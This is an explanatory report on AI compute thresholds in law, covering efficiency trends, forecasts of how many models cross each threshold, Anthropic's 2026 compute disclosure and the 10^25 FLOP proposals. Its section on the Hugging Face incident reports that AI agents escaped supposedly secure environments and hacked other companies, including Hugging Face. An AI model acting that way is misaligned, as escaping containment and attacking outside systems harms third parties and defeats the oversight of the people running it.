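If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that first required 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, requires 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. That is only slightly more than GPT-3 used in 2020. A training run just under the EU's threshold can then achieve what previously required 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above California's threshold of 10^26. If the yearly factor is 6, the original capability requires, after three years, less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission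 uses as its indicator for a general-purpose model.

The dollar cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million. Three years later, at that rate, the same capability would cost about $78,000 with g = 3 and just under $10,000 with g = 6. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect: more people can afford a given level of performance. They also describe a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys a better model each year.

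Because some methods save more compute in larger runs, a value of g measured near 10^25 FLOP probably makes the figures for the original capability too low. The figures for a run just under the threshold are more reliable, since that run's compute stays the same.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

As training methods improve, a fixed threshold can become both over-inclusive, covering models that don't need scrutiny, and under-inclusive, missing models that do.

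Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run used 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set the threshold, the largest run three years later would use 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP at that rate. The threshold would have to rise 125-fold to keep pace with the largest run, but fall 27-fold to keep covering the original capability if the compute needed for it falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3). These two targets differ by a factor of 3,375, so no single threshold can meet both.

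Whether a law should still cover a model well behind the frontier depends on the law's purpose. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a threshold that still covers a model others have overtaken is over-inclusive. If a law is meant to address a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, there is no reason to exempt a model because better ones exist. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was dangerous when lawmakers set the threshold, a model trained with the same compute and better methods is probably more dangerous.

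Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP after three years would exclude many outdated models, but at g = 3 it would also exempt new models with capabilities that required 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would again cover the original capability, along with many other models. These include Gopher and Chinchilla, both from 2022 or earlier, and six of the seven models from 2025 and 2026 listed earlier, none of which reaches 10^25 FLOP in pretraining. The seventh, Qwen3-1.7B, would fall about 1% below the threshold.

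Heim and Koessler describe a possible regulatory dilemma as algorithms improve. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same capability now takes less compute. They can also be a reason to raise it, because startups and academics find it worthwhile to train models that fall under the law, and the regulator has to oversee them all. Cheaper chips add to this burden but don't change what a run of 10^25 FLOP can do, so raising the threshold because chips are cheaper means accepting more risk to reduce the oversight burden. The EU AI Act blurs this distinction between algorithms and hardware by listing improvements in both as reasons to update the threshold.

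They also treat the rate at which required compute falls as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to come down, because risk depends on more than capability. If society's defences improve, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

### How many models cross the line

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP, though it labelled only nine of those entries high-precision. It put only xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) above 10^26. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule them out.

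*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does the same for "notable" models, those that are state of the art, widely used, highly cited or historically important. It first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below that run as they have been since 2010, and counts how many pass each threshold.

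| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count in June 2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, forecast for the start of 2027 | | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, forecast for 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecast for the EU's threshold would come true even if the pace of model announcements did not increase. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. At that rate, the number of such models would grow from 33 to about 117 by the end of 2028.

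Most of the projected growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold comes from models falling behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median forecast is 14 to 16 a year through 2028. Epoch AI expects 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and a total of 235 above 10^26 FLOP by then. A regulator with a fixed threshold would therefore spend a growing share of its time on models behind the frontier.

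The largest known training runs have grown more slowly than forecast. The projections put the first runs above 10^27 FLOP about a year after the first above 10^26, which was Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but they also have a plausible reason not to attempt them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

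Companies now have enough hardware to train models far above both legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. If the whole site were used for one training run at 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would reach the EU's threshold in under five hours and 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks. How many models companies train at that scale depends mainly on how they choose to use their chips.

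The 10^26 forecasts may also have started from compute estimates that were too high. Anthropic said, according to IT之家, that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, most of which stayed below 10^26 FLOP in 2026. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. This overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models. In a test on models with known compute, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24. The average error was a factor of 2.2. Better training methods thus make it harder for outsiders to tell which models are above the threshold.

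### The Meek Models argument

Counts of large models matter less if small ones become nearly as good. Gundlach and colleagues argue that they will, because each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less. They use a version of the 2022 scaling law for compute-optimal training:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys 10^20 FLOP. One, the "meek" developer, spends $1,000 on every later model. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both get the same improvements, a factor of 2.8 a year from algorithms and 1.4 from hardware. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.92 a year and the leader's by 14. At 10^20 FLOP the loss is 0.85 above the floor, so after t years the gap between them is

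0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The gap between the leader and the meek developer grows to a peak of 0.20 nats after 3.3 years. It then shrinks because the leader has almost no loss left to remove, while the meek developer keeps improving. With the 2020 study's exponent of 0.057, the peak would come after about nine years.

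After about 8.4 years in the model, $1,000 pays for a training run that matches what 10^25 FLOP achieved at the start, with only 1.7 × 10^21 actual operations. No workable threshold could cover runs that small. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from spreading. They suggest that regulators would need far more capacity to monitor models, or would need to target something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. They also describe a "governance window", a period in which a few large organisations are well ahead and rules can focus on them.

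The argument that the two developers converge depends heavily on measuring the lead in loss. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The leader's extra spending would widen the gap on that scale by 0.168 × ln 3.57, or 0.21, every year without limit. After five years the gap would be about 1.07, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

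Even the loss gap is larger than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap peaks and only about 30, a sentence or two, after ten years. The delay before the meek developer catches up also keeps growing. It matches the leader's five-year model after 9.7 years and the leader's ten-year model after 19.3.

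Their benchmark evidence has a similar weakness. They convert loss into scores on the MMLU exam questions with a curve that levels off at 80%, because no model in their data scored higher. Two models near that ceiling will get similar scores even if their abilities differ. The researchers partly address this by modelling tasks that require several correct answers in a row, on which the leading model keeps its advantage longer. If one model gets 80% of single questions right and another gets 70%, their chances of getting five in a row right are about 33% and 17%.

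The assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, or a factor of 1.3 a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improve at that rate while the leader's improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the gap peaks at 0.43 nats instead of 0.20. After ten years it is still 0.32, more than three times as large as in the original model. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders may also keep their best methods to themselves.

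Real-world data give the training argument only limited support. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models ($0.50 to $1 per million tokens) were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But a low price is weak evidence of low training compute, since overtrained models are also cheap to run. When the researchers used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be steady or growing.

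They acknowledge that their model may not apply to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They expect convergence because all the models approach the same limit, perfect prediction of human text, but a model that learns by trying tasks can go beyond that limit. Moreover, a small advantage can decide a contest between attackers and defenders. The argument is persuasive as a warning that existing capabilities will become cheap, but much less so as a forecast that large budgets will stop buying better models.

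### New dangers and the largest runs

Pilz and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same improvement in efficiency. They imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a dangerous capability that appears once a model performs well enough. As methods improve, the large company reaches that capability first, then the medium-sized one, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has advanced further and may have discovered a more dangerous capability. Its lead is longer still if its budget also grows.

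Heim and Koessler accordingly consider models above the current frontier the most important ones to cover, since nobody yet knows what they can do. On this view, a threshold can do useful work without covering every dangerous model, provided that it catches each new capability the first time. The drift then determines how long the law continues to cover that capability. If it first appears in a run of C operations and the threshold is T, new models can have it without crossing the line after

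ln(C/T) / ln g years

The table is for a capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of Grok 4. The highest factor is Epoch AI's best guess for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach it.

| Yearly factor, g | Time until the capability needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Time until it needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 26 months |
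| 10 | 8 months | 20 months |

Regulators and developers can use this time to test the model, warn others and prepare defences. For example, a company might use its strongest model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues caution that this may not work in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

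Capabilities can also spread without anyone else training a comparable model, if a developer releases its model's weights or someone steals them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that models with downloadable weights trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is shorter than any period in the table. Some developers of the downloadable models may have crossed a threshold themselves, but once the weights are public, a duty on the next training run does not affect existing copies.

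The largest training runs don't always reach a capability first. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, yet AlphaFold's compute was a thousandth of even the special threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. Developers with the most compute also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a natural ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves them very little.

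Among general-purpose models, the argument holds only if whoever discovers a new capability also uses more compute than the threshold. A company with much better methods than its rivals can lead while using less. If it keeps those methods secret to protect its lead, the regulator won't know how little compute the model took, and a dangerous capability could first appear below the threshold.

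## Did the 10^26 threshold miss frontier models in 2026?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had both worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below the threshold of 10^26 training FLOP in California's SB 53. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world.

### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

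McCandlish wrote on X that the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities." Many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic did not give a total for any single model or explain how it counts operations. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to publishing even this much, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

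*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes post-training. A figure for pretraining alone would have been much less informative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models. A Claude model just below 10^26 by Anthropic's count could therefore be above it by the EU's.

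According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. The total compute used in one training run no longer shows how capable the resulting model is. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

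Anthropic did publish the pretraining loss of its models and their scores on an in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
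| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on the same index, although Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and ran its own models at their best internal settings. On these figures, all the Claude models from Opus 5.5 down, except the August internal one, score higher than OpenAI's best released model. The compute disclosure covers only released models, so it doesn't show how much compute the three internal ones took. The strongest of those three scores 6.9 points higher than any model Anthropic has released.

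### Which models may still exceed 10^26

The largest models could still be above the threshold, because the statement only covers "most" models. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and the smaller ones alone could make up the majority. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. He suggests Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, as frontier models that could be below the threshold.

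If Nesov is right, the threshold missed models that led the field for a time but covered the strongest ones. It may also cover Anthropic's next large model. The company has postponed that model's pretraining to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times California's threshold. Kaplan's claim that a developer could stay at the frontier below 10^26 FLOP does not mean that Anthropic plans to.

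backslashN worries more about international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, more clusters are large enough, and some of them may escape monitoring. Nesov thinks this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

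### The claim that leading models use 10^27 FLOP

Four days before Anthropic's disclosure, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP. He was arguing against a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that a threshold 100 times below the frontier would burden developers of much less capable models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

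Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is more than ten times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Both claims could be true if other companies use far more compute than Anthropic, or if Sacks had the next generation of models in mind. But Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Sacks's figure, and EconoTimes does not report his source. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 1% of the compute for a 10^27 FLOP run but about 12% of the compute for a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the threshold look much less excessive.

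A disagreement this large can persist because outsiders have to infer compute from indirect evidence. Nesov, for example, worked from what Anthropic charges for its models. A price and an assumed profit margin suggest how much chip time each token takes. With an assumption about how efficiently the chips run, that gives the number of active parameters, and a guess at the number of training tokens per parameter then gives the compute. After the disclosure he revised his estimate for the Opus 4 models:

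| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip capacity in use when serving | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Nesov had no new information about prices. He changed three assumptions that outsiders can't check, which moved his estimate from three times California's threshold to below it. He also now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. This affects any estimate based on chip time, because the same chips perform at least twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format.

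Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. In March 2025, Simon Willison (2025) reposted a note from a writer whom the company had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 also depends on outside estimates, and it will be too high if outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's.

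Even people with inside access may be unable to publish what they learn. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic itself complains that the world can't see inside AI laboratories and proposes regular reports on how they allocate compute. Such reports would help, but applying a threshold requires a count for each model, which a breakdown of a company's total compute doesn't provide.

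Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the December disclosure either, but it is better evidence than Sacks's figure because the company has the training records. It is also specific enough for an auditor to check.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

A compute threshold can also determine which incidents a company has to report. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies.

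IT之家 reports that McCandlish argues that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. That would make sense if the model behind OpenAI's agents was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but McCandlish also says that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. Without OpenAI's total, the incident is a plausible but unconfirmed example of the threshold failing.

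California responded to this and dozens of similar incidents with a review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it released on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting its emergency-services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

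- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified ways to shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

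None of these sets a new compute threshold. But standards for all AI companies would make the 10^26 threshold less important, because a developer could not avoid them by training with less compute. The state would still need a way to decide which companies have the more expensive duties, such as independent testing throughout development.

The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. Anthropic's disclosure points to a different gap. Better training methods kept most of its models under the threshold, even though they are at the frontier and the company is not small.

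### The proposals for 10^25

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. Two pieces of proposed legislation use the same figure.

| Proposal | Scope at 10^25 FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recommendation | Models from large AI developers | Company position since June 2026 |
| Draft federal bill | Frontier models | Circulating in Congress in October 2026 |
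| California's AB 1 | Frontier models, in a revision of SB 53 | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

The public learned of the federal draft from its critics. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks says Anthropic wrote the draft. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what he wants from federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Representative Lori Trahan has a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated version would set a federal minimum for AI rules and treat recursive self-improvement as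 a catastrophic risk.

California's bill is further along. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with the Assembly speaker as co-author and the state attorney general as a sponsor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with a lower threshold, evaluators inside the companies and stronger enforcement. He supports the bill and expects it to pass in a similar form once its drafters fix some technical problems. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the review's recommendations after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

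SB 27, a second bill introduced the same day, would regulate how companies use compute as well as how much goes into a model. Mowshowitz describes limits on the share of compute a company may use for AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before the company can use a new model for research. Unlike a threshold for single training runs, these limits could slow a company that keeps improving its models without ever training a very large one.

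Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, would only partly offset the fall in compute needed for a given capability since governments first chose 10^26. That figure appeared in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, 38 months before AB 1. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes about 3 × 10^24 now. At a factor of 6, it takes about 3 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore still miss new models with the capabilities that 10^26 was meant to catch. It would, however, cover more of Anthropic's models, as McCandlish expects.

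### The cost to smaller firms

Sacks's objection is strongest if compute is the only test. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP dates from 2024. If chip performance per dollar has kept improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $3 million in 2026, which many startups can afford. The price will keep falling while the threshold stays fixed. This partly supports Sacks's warning, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., that the federal draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", at least among companies that train their own large models. He concedes that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

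Supporters of a lower threshold can reply that a revenue test would limit its reach. In 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53's definition of a large developer "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups," and legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. If AB 1 changed only the compute threshold, a startup that crossed 10^25 but stayed below the revenue cutoff would face only the law's lighter duties, transparency and incident reports.

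AB 1 changes more than the compute figure, so its final burden on a startup depends on who has to admit evaluators and pay for testing. In Mowshowitz's reading, AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories. SB 53's drafters had earlier dropped a similar requirement, which would have required independent audits starting in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

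A revenue test can also miss well-funded developers, because a company can raise money long before it sells anything. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company with no customers and $700 million from investors could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties under SB 53.

### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic is asking for rules that would apply to it and its competitors. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. The lower threshold would not change which models the law covers for a rival whose models all exceed 10^26. By this reasoning, the proposal goes against Anthropic's interest, but the reasoning depends on the company's belief about competitors whose compute it cannot see.

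Anthropic could also gain. It already lets outside evaluators work inside its offices, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that doesn't yet do so. According to Hashim and colleagues, the stock market valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion in November, and a company that size can spread compliance costs over far more business than a startup can. Investors may also like that it builds leading models with less compute than people assumed.

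Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since the serious restrictions fall on them. This is his reply to the critics he expects to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. His argument is convincing for SB 27, which could directly slow those companies' research. For the 10^25 threshold, it depends on the revenue test. A high one would put nearly all the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but without one, Anthropic would be helping to write rules that weigh most heavily on much smaller companies.

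## Should the law keep, update or replace compute thresholds?

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold as it is, change the figure as training methods improve, or use a different test to decide which models and companies deserve scrutiny. These options can be judged by whether a developer can know before training if the law will cover its model, whether outsiders can verify the answer, whether the test keeps pace with better methods, and whether it tracks risk. California already requires its Department of Technology to consider the first two when it reviews SB 53's definitions. No option does well on all four, because the quantities that are easiest to count in advance tend to be poor guides to what the finished model can do.

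### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the compute threshold as an "initial filter," used only to select which models regulators look at. Evaluations of those models then determine what developers must do about the risks. The filter should give regulators information about models that could cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding them. A law can also attach precautions to the threshold, as long as a regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by researchers mostly at the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and recommends that the law include a way to update it. The article adds that courts could use compute even without a statutory threshold, for example as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

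Compute suits a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it with little effort. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code. That check is weaker for developers with their own data centres, and chip-hours alone don't show which model they were used to train. Outsiders overestimated the compute used for the Claude models, which suggests that verification requires an auditor with access to the training records.

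In the best-known critique, a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker argues that policymakers treat training compute as a measure of how likely a model is to cause harm, although the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep outperforming much larger ones, so a threshold can soon become obsolete. Hooker also raises the problem of dividing limited resources between present harms and possible future ones. A threshold above every existing model, as 10^26 FLOP appears to have been in 2023, does not address present harms.

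Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real challenges but overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. A threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely, because the next stage of review can clear the harmless models.

That reply works better for false alarms than for misses. Suppose developers train 200 models in a year and ten of them deserve scrutiny. A threshold that flags 40 models, including nine of those ten, is imprecise because the other 31 are harmless. It is still useful, because regulators examine 40 models instead of 200 and find nearly all the ones that matter. Now suppose better training methods bring five of the nine below the threshold. Regulators then find only four of the ten, and the threshold does not help them find the other six. The reply therefore does not resolve Hooker's point about obsolescence unless the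 law provides another way to find the models that the threshold misses. EU law does, because the Commission can designate models, but California law does not.

Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse proxy gradually and other metrics to become relevant as it did. Anthropic's 2026 disclosure suggests this has happened for at least one leading developer.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Anthropic's capability index gives GPT-4o 127 points and o1 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under a legal compute count, the two models would be almost the same. Epoch AI also reported that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five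 months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would grow from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal share in about five months. Such growth can't last long. But as long as post-training adds more capability per operation than pretraining does, adding the two together understates what the model can do.

Thresholds may also encourage developers to stay below them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that large developers can avoid scrutiny by using less compute, while startups, academics and most Chinese companies already have to use less because they have little of it. Anyone can freely copy many of the resulting methods. Heim and Koessler answer that ordinary progress in efficiency isn't evasion, and that with any given method, less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute is also expensive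 enough that developers would try to save it even without a law.

Their answer is less convincing close to the threshold. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^25. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, this raises the part of the loss above the floor by only about 1%, so the developer gives up little to avoid the duties. Heim and Koessler also thought that the exact counting method mattered little while compute was growing fourfold a year, since each generation would pass a threshold by a wide margin. The method matters much more when several leading models are just below the threshold.

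California's lawmakers have already moved away from compute as the only test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the change in SB 1047, a 2024 bill. As introduced, it covered models above 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed covered only those whose compute also cost more than $100 million, along with some companies that fine-tuned such models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

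Newsom then convened experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They considered compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but thought it worked best alongside other metrics for most purposes. They also found thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's actual effects promising, but warned of practical difficulties. SB 53 adopted part of this advice by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

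### Updating the figure

The European Commission's power to amend its threshold and California's annual review both depend on officials noticing when a threshold is out of date. This is difficult mainly because regulators learn most about models above the threshold, while the evidence for lowering it comes from models below it.

A light reporting duty that starts well below the main threshold would help. Developers might report a model's compute and a few standard test results without taking on the full safety duties. The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models already come close to this. Updating the threshold also makes it harder for developers to plan, but a legislature can reduce this problem by applying a new figure only to training runs that start after a set date.

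A relative threshold would update automatically. The law could, for example, cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models in that range will stay small and nearly constant, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable. Developers usually don't know how much compute their rivals use, so an official body would have to collect the figures confidentially and publish the resulting threshold, perhaps once a year.

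This approach works poorly when training budgets stall but methods keep improving. A largest run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of Grok 4, gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25. If nobody trains a larger model for three years, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the threshold stays the same even though that capability now takes only 1/27 as much compute.

| Years later | Largest run | Relative threshold | Original compute that a run just under the threshold now matches |
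|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

The threshold is in effect fixed. After about 25 months, a developer can match the original leading model without falling under the law. If the yearly factor is 6, this takes about 15 months.

As training budgets grow, the exempt models become even stronger. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises with it, and a developer just below the threshold can match the original leader after ten months. A single company can also move the threshold for everyone. If it trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP even if the new model turned out to be mediocre, and a model like Grok 4 would then be right at the threshold.

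Supporters can answer that a relative threshold is meant to find models near the frontier, where nobody yet knows the dangers. This aim suits the EU's legal test but not a law against a particular danger, because that danger remains when stronger models appear. A relative threshold based on compute can also miss a frontier developer that trains unusually efficiently, as Anthropic may do.

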